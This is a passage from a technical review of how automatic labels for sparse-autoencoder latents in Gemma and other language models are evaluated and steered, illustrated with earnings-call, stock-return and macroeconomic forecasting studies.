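When Gemma makes the forecast, the latent's effect on later layers also matters. The finding by Chen and colleagues about business investment shows that latents which activate on corporate-finance phrases influenced the answer, but not that they conveyed corporate finance to the rest of the model. A latent's effect can differ greatly from the text that activates it. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but Paulo and colleagues could find no simple description of the text that activates it.

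Output-based methods can also label latents with no known activating passages. These latents make up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 SAEs on Neuronpedia. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels and the tokens behind them to write prompts for such latents, and got 62% of the residual-stream latents they sampled to fire. But they tried about 1,600 prompts per latent and counted any activation as a success. Most of the successful prompts they report were a start-of-text marker and a single token, so it isn't clear that the latents would ever fire on an earnings call.

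Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best in their tests. Neuronpedia's newer labelling method, *np_max-act-logits*, shows the labelling model both the text around the strongest activations and the ten tokens the latent promotes most. However, Neuronpedia warns in its post *The Residual Stream* that automatic labels are often wrong.

### One latent, five labels

Suppose a latent responds to steep falls of any kind, whether in prices, temperatures or attendance. The table shows labels that each method might give it.

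| Method | Possible label | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages in general text | "falling temperatures" | The corpus contains many weather reports |
| Passages of all strengths | "changes and measurements" | Weak activations on any change make the label too broad |
| Economic topics | "Financial Distress" | No phrases about falls outside economics |
| The model's own definition | "failure or decline" | The model turns a direction of change into a judgement |
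| Promoted tokens | "percentages" | Numbers often follow a word such as "fell" |

An analyst would draw different conclusions from each of these labels. "Financial Distress", the most tempting one to put beside an earnings forecast, would be wrong whenever the executives were describing a fall in their costs.

The methods fail in different ways, so comparing their labels for the same latent is an easy way to find mistakes. If the topic method gives "Financial Distress" and the general passages are about the weather, someone should read the earnings calls before using either label. Agreement is more reassuring, but the labels could share the same error if both come from the strongest activations.

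## Testing a label on text it was not written from

A label usually fits the passages it was written from, so checking it against them proves little. Researchers instead give a judge (a person or a language model) the label and some new text, and measure how well the judge can tell where the latent fires.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation, the oldest of these tests, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The judge reads the label and a passage, then predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

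Paulo and colleagues added two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers from the judge. In detection, the judge reads five passages at a time and decides whether each one fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits. If the label is "supply shortages" and an executive says "we could not get enough chips, but demand held up", the judge should accept the passage in detection. In fuzzing, the judge should accept it if "enough chips" is marked and reject it if "demand held up" is marked.

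Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per latent. At that rate, testing all 7,278 labelled latents in the stock-return study would cost about $43. Fuzzing costs slightly more, and simulation costs 5 to 30 times as much.

In a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the labels had a median score of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, where the score is the share of passages the judge gets right. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both. A typical label is therefore informative, but a quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection.

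The tests agree only in part. Over 800 labels, fuzzing scores correlated at 0.74 with both detection and simulation scores, but detection and simulation scores correlated at only 0.46 with each other. For one latent, the label "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The latent activates on words such as "is" in certain sentences. When the judge saw "is" marked in the fuzzing test, it correctly accepted the passage. In the detection test, which has no marks, the label gave the judge little help because almost any passage contains a linking verb. The label describes the tokens well but leaves out the contexts in which they activate the latent.

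A regression on an earnings call would need both. If this latent were one of its inputs, an analyst who knew only the label would expect every "is" in the transcript to contribute.

People also rated how well 81 of the labels matched particular passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so none of the three methods replaces a human reader.

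### Easy comparisons favour broad labels

A detection test's result depends heavily on the passages where the latent does not fire. Researchers usually pick these at random from general text, so most have nothing to do with the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that broad labels can then score well even when inaccurate, because the score depends mostly on whether the label covers the passages that activate the latent.

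Suppose a latent fires only when a firm lowers its forecast, but its label is "business and finance". A judge uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on each of 100 activating passages and 100 random web passages. The activating passages are all about business, so the judge accepts them all. If 5 of the random passages are also about business, it wrongly accepts those and gets 195 out of 200 right, or 97.5%. If both sets came from earnings calls instead, nearly every passage would be about business, so the judge would accept nearly all of them and score about 50%.

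Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing harder comparison passages, such as those that activate latents with similar decoder directions. Passages from the same earnings calls would also be harder and resemble the text the classifier processes.

### Intruder tests

A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the latent has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, distinguish these cases with a test that uses no label. The evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent at similar strengths, and one, the intruder, does not activate it at all. The activating tokens are marked, as are randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. An evaluator who sees what the four passages have in common should be able to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

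Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.84 across latents, so a language model could do most of the testing. However, Paulo and Belrose designed the test and were also its only human evaluators, and the latents came from a much smaller model than Gemma 2 9B.

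In another version of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one, the intruder, activates it at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four passages came from the strongest tenth. The strongest and weakest passages therefore often differ in some visible way, and a label written from one group may not describe the other.

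An intruder test on passages from earnings calls would help show whether a latent such as the "awards and achievements" one in the earnings-call study responds to something people can recognise. If people can't find the intruder, rewriting the label won't help. Even if they can, they still have to check that the label names what the latent responds to.

### Scoring well without reading the label

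A judge's score is evidence for a label only if the judge needs the label to get that score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) found that judges often don't need it. He examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The judges, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of other passages it rejects.

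Chen compared the judges with a rule that accepts a passage if its middle token is marked. The rule uses neither the label nor the words in the passage, but its balanced accuracy was 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. It cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation and marks the token where that activation occurs. In 91.3% of activating passages, this was the ninth token, the middle of the passage. In non-activating passages, the software marks random positions, but it restarts the random-number generator from the same seed every time, so the marks always land in the same places, which almost never include the middle.

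The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and inferred which version had produced them. The version affects only the positions of the marks in the non-activating passages. If those positions were random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 instead of 0.979, and it would beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so it doesn't depend on the uncertain positions, and it scores 0.969. It works because the software puts an average of 3.6 marks on a non-activating passage and 1.9 on an activating one.

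The financial studies take their latents from Gemma, for which Chen found only 27 stored runs on 12 latents. The passages in these runs are longer, and the peak can fall anywhere in them, so the middle-token rule scores only 0.552. Counting the marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges.

The judges did not necessarily use these shortcuts. For each of three judges, Chen looked at the 16 passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were activating passages with no mark in the middle, and the judges accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark in the middle, and all three judges rejected every one. The judges therefore rarely followed the middle mark, though 16 passages is a very small sample. They may have used the number of marks to some extent, because they tended to do better on latents where counting marks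 also worked better.

A separate experiment showed that a judge can get a good score by reading the label. Chen cut passages at random positions from ordinary web text, so that the peak could fall anywhere, and ran simulation on 49 latents with Jev, a commercial model. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right label, but only 0.013 when it was given another latent's label. No rule based on position scored above 0.015 when applied to all the latents. On the passages Neuronpedia had stored for the same latents, Jev scored 0.478. Those passages were also shorter and included a different mix of text, so the position shortcut may not explain the whole difference. The latents ranked similarly on the two sets of passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732.

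Chen recommends publishing the judge's score beside the score of the best label-blind rule, and counting the judge's score as evidence only if it is higher than the rule's and drops when the labels are shuffled. He also recommends cutting passages at random positions and giving the non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as the activating ones, but he did not build a fuzzing test that does this.

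He also found that delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, tests a label partly on passages used to write it. The version he checked picks both sets of passages with the same seed, so 10 of the 50 activating passages in each test were ones the label was written from.

A test on earnings calls could also be passed without using the label. If a latent fires mostly while analysts ask questions, and the comparison passages come from anywhere in the call, a rule that accepts every question would score well with any label. Matching the comparison passages to the latent's passages by speaker and position in the call would prevent this.

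### How the settings change the scores

Removing such shortcuts doesn't make a score precise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent keeps its score when a setting changes. They used latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the labels, or the wording of the labels.

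They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{between}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{within}$ is the variance of one latent's score as the setting changes. A value near 1 means each latent's score changes little with the setting, relative to the differences between latents. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the Pythia value first, then the Apertus value.

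| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Passages drawn | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Latents' scores changed a great deal between different draws from the same corpus. A change of corpus can reasonably alter a latent's score, because the latent may behave differently there, but a new draw from the same corpus shouldn't. On detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than they would by chance. These changes don't show up in the averages. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora.

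A low value in the table can mean a large error, but it can also arise when all the labels are about equally good. The study covers one judge, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each model. Anyone who relies on a particular latent should still repeat its test with new passages, which van der Ben and colleagues recommend doing before comparing scores.

Testing a label on more passages also makes the result more precise. If a judge is right about 75% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 10 percentage points with 20 passages and about 3 with 200. The added precision matters a lot for the five labels shown beside an earnings forecast, though little for an average over hundreds of latents.

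### A good score can go with mostly wrong firings

To compare labels, He and colleagues used both passages written to fit the label and neutral passages. Real text rarely contains equal numbers of the two.

Suppose a latent labelled "supply shortages" fires on 90% of passages about shortages and on 10% of all others. With equal numbers of each, it gives the right answer 90% of the time. Now suppose that only 1% of the passages in real earnings calls are about shortages. Out of 10,000 passages, the numbers are:

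| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About shortages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| About something else | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The latent fires on 1,080 passages, but only 90 of them are about shortages. An analyst who relied on its label to tell what one of these passages was about would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

This 8% is the latent's precision, the share of its firings that fit the label. Its recall is 90%, the share of fitting passages on which it fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, score latents on both measures, using synthetic data in which they know where each concept is present. If $r$ is the recall, $q$ the share of other passages on which the latent fires, and $p$ the share of passages with the concept, the precision is

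$$\frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)}$$

For at least half of its firings to fit the label (a precision of 50%), the latent could fire on no more than 0.9% of the passages that don't fit the label. If it fired on 3% of them, precision would be 23%. A handful of neutral passages is too few to distinguish between these two rates.

Detection would reveal the problem if its activating passages were sampled at random from all the firings, because the judge would reject about 92% of them. It would miss the problem if the passages came only from the strongest activations and those happened to be the 90 passages about shortages.

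### Weak activations in a long call

A regression on summed activations depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. Suppose that in a call of 11,000 tokens, the shortages latent fires at 15 on 10 tokens about shortages. It also fires at 2 on 110 other tokens, or 1% of the call, where the executives are discussing delivery schedules. The sum is

$$10 \times 15 + 110 \times 2 = 150 + 220 = 370$$

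and 59% of it has nothing to do with shortages.

The label fits only 8% of the latent's 120 firings. A test on just the strongest tenth would make it seem 83% accurate, because 10 of those 12 tokens fit. The firings that fit account for 41% of the total activation. This is the relevant figure for the regression, which multiplies the latent's summed activation by one weight.

A second call that was twice as long, with the same rate of weak firings, would have a higher sum, 440, even if nobody on it mentioned a shortage.

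Dividing by the number of tokens would put the two calls in the right order, at 0.034 and 0.020, but 59% of the first call's value would still come from other topics. Taking the maximum would give 15 and 2, which the label describes well, but it would not distinguish one remark about shortages from a long discussion of them. Another option is to ignore activations below some level, such as 5, and check whether the classifier still predicts as well. If it doesn't, the weak activations carry information about earnings that the label doesn't describe.

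### Passages the latent misses

A latent can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. Ordinary detection tests rarely reveal this because the missed passages are rare. Suppose the shortages latent fired on only 10 of the 100 shortage passages instead of 90. The 90 it missed would be among at least 9,000 passages on which it didn't fire, so a random sample of 100 of those would include about one missed passage.

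One cause is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. They studied latents for the first letter of a word, because it is easy to check which words start with a given letter. According to the summary in *HiPACE* (2026), a latent for words starting with S may fire on most of them but skip particular ones. A more specific latent fires on those words instead.

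The penalty on firing latents can lead a latent to miss text that fits its label. Suppose an SAE has one latent for supply problems and another for chip shortages, and training adds a penalty of 0.1 for each latent that fires. If both fire when an executive mentions a chip shortage, the penalty is 0.2. If the chip latent's decoder direction also includes what supply problems have in common, that latent can reconstruct the model's activation vector by itself, and the penalty falls to 0.1. Training therefore stops the supply latent from firing on chip shortages, although it still fires on shortages of steel or nurses.

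In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent fires on 7 of 10 cases and other latents cover the remaining 3, so its recall is 70% and the absorption score is 30%. Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs. The stock-return study's SAE is about eight times as wide as the smaller one in the earnings-call study, so it may be more prone to absorption.

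*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for numerical quantities may stop firing on dates or percentages once the SAE has separate latents for those. The general latent would then miss many of the numbers in an earnings call, because many of them are percentages. If a study selects only some latents, and keeps the general one but drops the one for percentages, the classifier receives no information about percentages from either, and readers can't tell this from the list of labels.

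Small changes in wording can also stop a latent from activating. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then counted how many also activated it. In early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent when the language model also had the latent's automatic label, so the labels may have been misleading.

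Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026). They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a rewording of it. Common latents did so more than 95% of the time. Rare latents, which fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, did so 65% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 latents and K = 32, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 latents and K = 128.

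In tests that varied K and the number of latents separately, raising K from 32 to 128 lowered the rare latents' share from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while the number of latents made little difference. With a large K, many latents are close to the cut-off for being kept. Rewording the text can then push a latent below it, even if the meaning is unchanged. The latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

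Raising K therefore has a drawback, but lowering it makes the SAE sparser, and sparser SAEs have more absorption. Huang and colleagues also tried adding a training term that keeps active latents above their competitors after a paraphrase. On GPT-2 texts they had not used for tuning, the term raised the rare latents' share from 46.7% to 55.5%, but it did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

Their figures may not apply directly to the financial studies. The Gemma Scope SAEs give each latent its own threshold, so a latent can be active without ranking among the top K. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's token vectors before applying the SAE, whereas the earnings-call study applies it to every token and then sums. Some latents should no longer be active after a paraphrase, because they respond to a particular word. The correct label for such a latent would be "the word 'shortage'", for example,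 rather than "supply shortages".

### A test for earnings calls

A test of the labels shown beside an earnings forecast should use earnings calls like those the classifier processes, but none that were used to write the labels. The calls should preferably come from other firms and a later period. The test should focus on the latents that contribute most to the forecasts.

Testers should compute activations on the full transcript, processed exactly as it is for the classifier, before cutting out passages for people to read. Even one missing token can change the values. Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's passages and compared them with the stored values. The median correlation was 0.978 with the special token that marks the start of a text and 0.082 without it.

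To measure precision, one can sort all the firings in these calls into ten bands by strength and draw 20 at random from each. People then read the 200 passages and decide which fit the label. If $v_b$ is the share of the latent's total activation that comes from band $b$, and $q_b$ is the share of passages from that band that fit, then the share of the total that fits the label is approximately

$$\sum_b v_b\, q_b$$

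In the 11,000-token call, all the strong firings fit the label, and they supply 41% of the total. None of the weak firings, which supply the other 59%, fit the label, so the result is 41%, as before. A simple average over bands would give a different answer, because bands with equal numbers of firings contribute different amounts to the total.

Measuring recall requires finding passages about the concept without using the latent. Suppose the calls contain 50,000 passages, and a search with keywords and a language model flags 2,000 that might be about shortages. Raters read 200 of these and find that 120 are, which suggests 1,200 in total among the flagged passages. The latent fires on 84 of the 120, or 70%. Raters also need to read a sample of the other 48,000, because the search will have missed some passages about shortages. If they read 400 and find 2, that suggests about 240 more. If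 the latent fires on one of those two, the overall recall is about 67%. The estimate for the unflagged passages is imprecise because it depends on only two examples, but omitting it would mean assuming that the search found everything.

The raters should not know whether the latent fired, what the classifier predicted or whether the firm beat its forecast. Someone who knows that a call came before a bad quarter may read a neutral remark as a sign of trouble. At least two people should rate each passage, since people may disagree about what a label like "supply shortages" covers. A language model could rate a larger sample if its ratings match the human ones on passages that both have rated.

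Some of the ratings should use a different latent's label as a comparison. If 60% of the activating passages fit the latent's own label, that is weaker evidence for the label when 45% of the activating passages also fit another latent's label, such as "cost pressures". Other useful comparisons are a very broad label, such as "business conditions", and rules that ignore the label and use only the speaker, the position in the call and the length of the passage. The latent's own label should do clearly better than all of these, and should still do so when the test is repeated with new passages.

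A label can pass the test even if the latent responds to something that usually appears alongside what the label describes. Editing passages to change one without the other can show which of them the latent responds to. For example, latent 24250 in the earnings-call study could respond to supply or to natural gas. The table shows four versions of an invented sentence and what each explanation predicts.

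| Sentence | If the latent responds to supply | If it responds to natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Gas producers expanded, so supply rose | Fires | Fires |
| Chip makers expanded, so supply rose | Fires | Silent |
| Gas customers paid their bills on time | Silent | Fires |
| Chip customers paid their bills on time | Silent | Silent |

Each version should go in the same place in the same call, so that the text before it stays the same. Each should have several wordings, because a single rewording might stop the latent from firing for an incidental reason. If the latent fires on both sentences about gas and neither sentence about chips, "natural gas" is the better label, and raters should then test that label on passages that nobody has used yet.

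## Testing a label by changing the latent

Detection, fuzzing and the other tests above measure where a latent fires. A latent inside a language model also affects what the model does next, and a label that describes the firing well may still describe that effect badly. Researchers study the effect by steering the latent, which means raising or lowering it while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

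### How steering works

Chen and colleagues run a prompt through Gemma up to the layer where the SAE sits. At every token of the prompt, they add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction $d_j$ to the internal vector $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises the latent and a negative one lowers it. Changing the vectors this way leaves the SAE's error in place. The remaining layers then process the changed vectors and produce probabilities for the next token.

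In the earlier toy model, the internal vector was (3.2, 4.1) and the latent for a lowered forecast had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Steering along that direction with $\alpha$ = 5 changes the vector to (6.2, 8.1). The encoder would then return 6.2 for layoffs, 8.1 for debt and 10.2 for a lowered forecast. All three exceed the threshold of 4.5, whereas only the lowered-forecast latent fired before steering. Steering one latent can therefore switch on others whose directions overlap with it.

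Some latents are of little use for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a latent that fires strongly on the word "primary". Steering with it has no meaningful effect on the text, and steering very strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". SAEs had performed poorly on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The paper argues that they work well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them.

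Choosing latents by their correlation with a behaviour doesn't solve this either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

### An early test on neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on the neuron labels that OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best simulation scores. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test phrases that fit its label, and half of the phrases it fired on fit the label.

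Swapping activations between prompts tests whether a neuron has the effect its label predicts. Suppose a neuron's label says it represents years. GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron's activation is replaced with the value it had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron passes the year on to later layers, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

Changing a single neuron never had such an effect in their tasks, which included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. They therefore also swapped whole groups of neurons whose labels named the same concept. Except for numbers, these groups changed the answers in the expected way about as often as random groups did. Groups chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant words did so much more often. The activations therefore contained information about the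 neurons' effects, but most of it was missing from the labels.

These results concern single neurons in an old model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so labels for SAE latents may do better. The swap is still a useful method because it gives a neuron or latent a value that the model produces on real text, whereas steering can push it to a value that never occurs.

### Input scores and output scores

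More recently, He and colleagues scored each label separately on the two claims, using a pair of tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed. For the input score, a language model uses the label to write five texts that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the latent more strongly on average than the second five.

For the output score, the researchers hold the latent at a high value while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeat this separately for two randomly chosen latents. A judge then reads the label and picks the set of texts that fits it best, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. Some latents have much stronger effects than others, so the researchers adjust the value for each latent until it changes the next-token probabilities by a similar amount.

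The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, with the input score first and the output score second. Each cell covers 300 latents.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default labels | GPT-5 labels | Labels by He and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 63 / 63 | 77 / 63 | 77 / 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 70 / 57 | 86 / 64 | 84 / 72 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 67 / 64 | 73 / 62 | 83 / 68 |
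| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38 / 33 | 47 / 40 | 51 / 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49 / 69 | 63 / 70 | 68 / 76 |

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that Chen and colleagues use, GPT-5's labels beat the default ones by 14 points on input but by less than one on output. A better description of what activates a latent was no better at describing its effect. At layer 22 of the 27-billion-parameter model, the default labels did no better than guessing on output. (Each percentage has a standard error of up to about three points.)

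Rewarding labels for how strongly their texts activate the latent can make the labels worse at describing its effect. When He and colleagues generated more candidate labels per latent and trained on those whose texts activated it most strongly, the output score fell. They suggest that the selected labels were narrower. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues also found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score.

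Both tests are easy to pass. A label passes the input test even if the difference in activation is tiny. In the output test, the label "business and finance" would pass for any latent that makes the model discuss money, as long as the two random latents make it discuss other subjects. Replacing the random latents with ones that have similar labels would show whether the label identifies this latent or only its general subject.

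### Word clouds for 46 topics

Chen and colleagues use steering to check the labels they assigned by topic. They give Gemma the prompt "Give me 3 finance/economic concepts without explanation" and steer it towards each of their 46 topics in turn. Raising latents for derivatives produces words such as "option", "call" and "straddle", and raising those for governance produces "board", "succession" and "activist". They report that the words match the label for nearly every topic.

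These word clouds come from steering the three highest-scoring latents of each topic, one at a time. That covers at most 138 of the 7,278 labelled latents (1.9%), and these are the ones most likely to have good labels. Each cloud also combines the words from all three latents, so it could look right even if one latent produced "option" and "straddle" and the other two had no effect. Publishing a separate word list for each latent would avoid this problem.

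No judge matched the clouds to the topics without first seeing each cloud's label, and the paper includes no clouds from random latents. The prompt already asks for financial concepts, so even an unsteered answer would fit some of the topics. If a judge received the 46 clouds in random order and assigned the 46 labels to them, their score could be compared with chance.

The ten latents with the largest weights in the return regression include the ones with the puzzling "GDP" and "unemployment" labels. Steering these ten would have been a more useful check on the study's main explanation than steering the best examples of each topic. Even so, steering would test how the latents affect Gemma's text, while the regression uses only their activations.

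Chen and colleagues also used very large pushes, with $\alpha$ = 200, the largest value at which the text remained coherent. A model can produce coherent text even when its internal vectors are unlike any it normally produces, especially since the push applies at every token and most latents normally fire at only a few. It would help to measure the latent's highest activation on ordinary text and the effect of a push of the same length in a random direction.

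### Risk aversion by latent and by prompt

Economists increasingly use language models as simulated investors, and usually describe the investor's preferences in the prompt. Chen and colleagues compare this with steering a latent. They ask Gemma to choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. In the prompt version, they add an instruction to be 10%, 20% or more risk-averse than its baseline. In the SAE version, they keep the prompt the same and raise one latent from the "Risk Aversion" topic, which Neuronpedia labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

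Steering and the instructions both made Gemma more likely to choose Treasuries. The probability rose smoothly with steering but jumped with the instructions. The jumps also occurred with a larger model, GPT-5.5, and with steps of a few percent.

The smooth curve is weak evidence for the label, because the method for setting $\alpha$ aims to produce one. For a steering strength of $t$ percent, Chen and colleagues choose a target that lies $t$ percent of the way from the baseline probability $p_0$ to 1. They then compute the push that should reach it, using the gradient $g$ of the log-odds:

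$$\pi_t = p_0 + \frac{t}{100}(1-p_0), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(\pi_t) - \operatorname{logit}(p_0)}{g}$$

If the baseline probability of Treasuries is 0.2, a strength of 50% sets a target of 0.6. The log-odds must rise from −1.39 to 0.41, which takes a push of about 90 when the gradient is 0.02. A latent with a quarter of that gradient would get a push four times as large to reach the same target. The formula could therefore produce a fairly smooth curve for many latents with unrelated labels.

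Raising the latent, rather than lowering it, favoured the safe option, which is more informative. But a latent unrelated to risk would have the right sign about half the time. The safe option is also number 2 in all the investment prompts that the paper prints, so a latent that favours the answer "2" would produce the same result. Swapping the order of the options would rule this out.

Chen and colleagues also gave Gemma a choice in which risk aversion should make no difference. Project Alpha had a net present value of $12 million and Project Beta $7 million, and they told Gemma that both carried exactly the same risk. When they raised the latent, Gemma chose Alpha at every strength. When they instead gave it increasingly strong instructions to be risk-averse, it eventually chose Beta, the worse project.

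This result makes it less likely that the latent simply favours the answer "2", since Alpha is option 1. However, an intervention strong enough to change a close investment decision may be too weak to change an obvious answer. Most random latents would probably also leave the choice of Alpha unchanged. The result therefore supports the label only in combination with the first experiment, and it would help to know how many other latents change the investment choice but not the project choice.

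The paper attributes the prompt's failure to "concept leakage", meaning the instruction also changes concepts it was not supposed to change. In the project experiment, activation fell for "Capital Budgeting" and "Cost of Capital" and rose for "Beta" and "Hedging". In the investment experiment, the largest unintended change was about half the size of the change in "Risk Aversion".

These changes accompany the wrong answer but may not cause it. Gemma might instead choose the more modest project because the instruction suggests that the experimenter wants it. One could test the paper's explanation by restoring the capital-budgeting latents to their original values while keeping the instruction. If the explanation is right, Gemma should return to Alpha. The rise in "Beta" is also ambiguous, because the topic refers to a stock's sensitivity to the market but its latents may respond to the name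 of Project Beta.

The charts of concept leakage cover only the prompts. Chen and colleagues say that steering the latent changes other concepts much less, but this is partly true by construction at the layer where they add the push. The toy example shows that other latents can still switch on. A fair comparison of prompting and steering would measure activations in a later layer, after the model has processed the push, and use strengths that change the investment choice equally.

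### Correcting the Treasury-bill forecast

Gemma's forecasts from *Wall Street Journal* articles broadly matched the results of an earlier study for 13 of 14 economic quantities. The exception was the three-month Treasury bill rate, where the correlation with professional forecasts was −0.40. Most of the discrepancy came from the 2008 financial crisis, when Gemma predicted that the rate would rise.

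When Chen and colleagues asked about a housing crisis, Gemma generated an explanation in which investors rush to safe Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, because higher demand raises the price of a bill and lowers its rate. Chen and colleagues then raised the latent most strongly associated with quantitative easing (a central bank's purchases of bonds to stimulate the economy), using $\alpha$ = 100 for all articles and months. With this change, Gemma predicted a fall in rates in 2008, close to the professional forecasts.

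They chose both the quantity and the latent after seeing the error, so the improvement in 2008 can't show how well the correction works elsewhere. A latent that makes Gemma answer "decrease" to any question would also have corrected 2008. The sample also includes years when the Federal Reserve was raising rates, such as 2005 and 2017. If the latent helps Gemma take the central bank into account, the steered forecasts should still rise in those years. The rate cuts of 2001 and 2020 could also be tested, and raising other latents by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

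Gemma's new explanation also suggests that a broader label, "monetary stimulus", would fit the latent at least as well as "quantitative easing". It describes central banks lowering interest rates in a crisis to encourage borrowing, which is ordinary monetary policy, and doesn't mention buying bonds. But the explanation may not reflect how Gemma reached its answer, as the same paper argues about the model's stated reasons in general.

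### Steering the tone of news classifications

The largest experiment uses the Reuters alerts again. Gemma answers P to predict a positive return for the firm or N to predict a negative one. Without steering, it answers P for 67.6% of the alerts, although only 48.7% of the alerts came with a positive return. Chen and colleagues treat this as optimism and try to reduce it by lowering latent 111712, which Neuronpedia describes as expressions of positive sentiment and appreciation. For comparison, they also prompt Gemma to be more negative.

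| Strength | Positive answers, latent | Average return, positive alerts | Average return, negative alerts | Gap | Positive answers, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% | 1.72 | 0.0% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 1.01% | −0.76% | 1.77 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% | 1.89 | 67.6% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 0.89% | −1.11% | 2.00 | 83.2% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% | 2.21 | 92.6% |

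The returns are for the same day, and the columns correspond to the latent's strength. The gap, in percentage points, was calculated for this report from the paper's figures. The latent's strength and the prompt's strength are on different scales.

The share of positive answers changes steadily with the latent, as expected if the latent affects sentiment. But the latent might instead affect how often Gemma answers with the letter P, whatever it stands for. Chen and colleagues could check this by making P stand for a negative return. Instructions to be more negative had a far cruder effect, making Gemma answer N to almost everything, though milder wording might have worked better.

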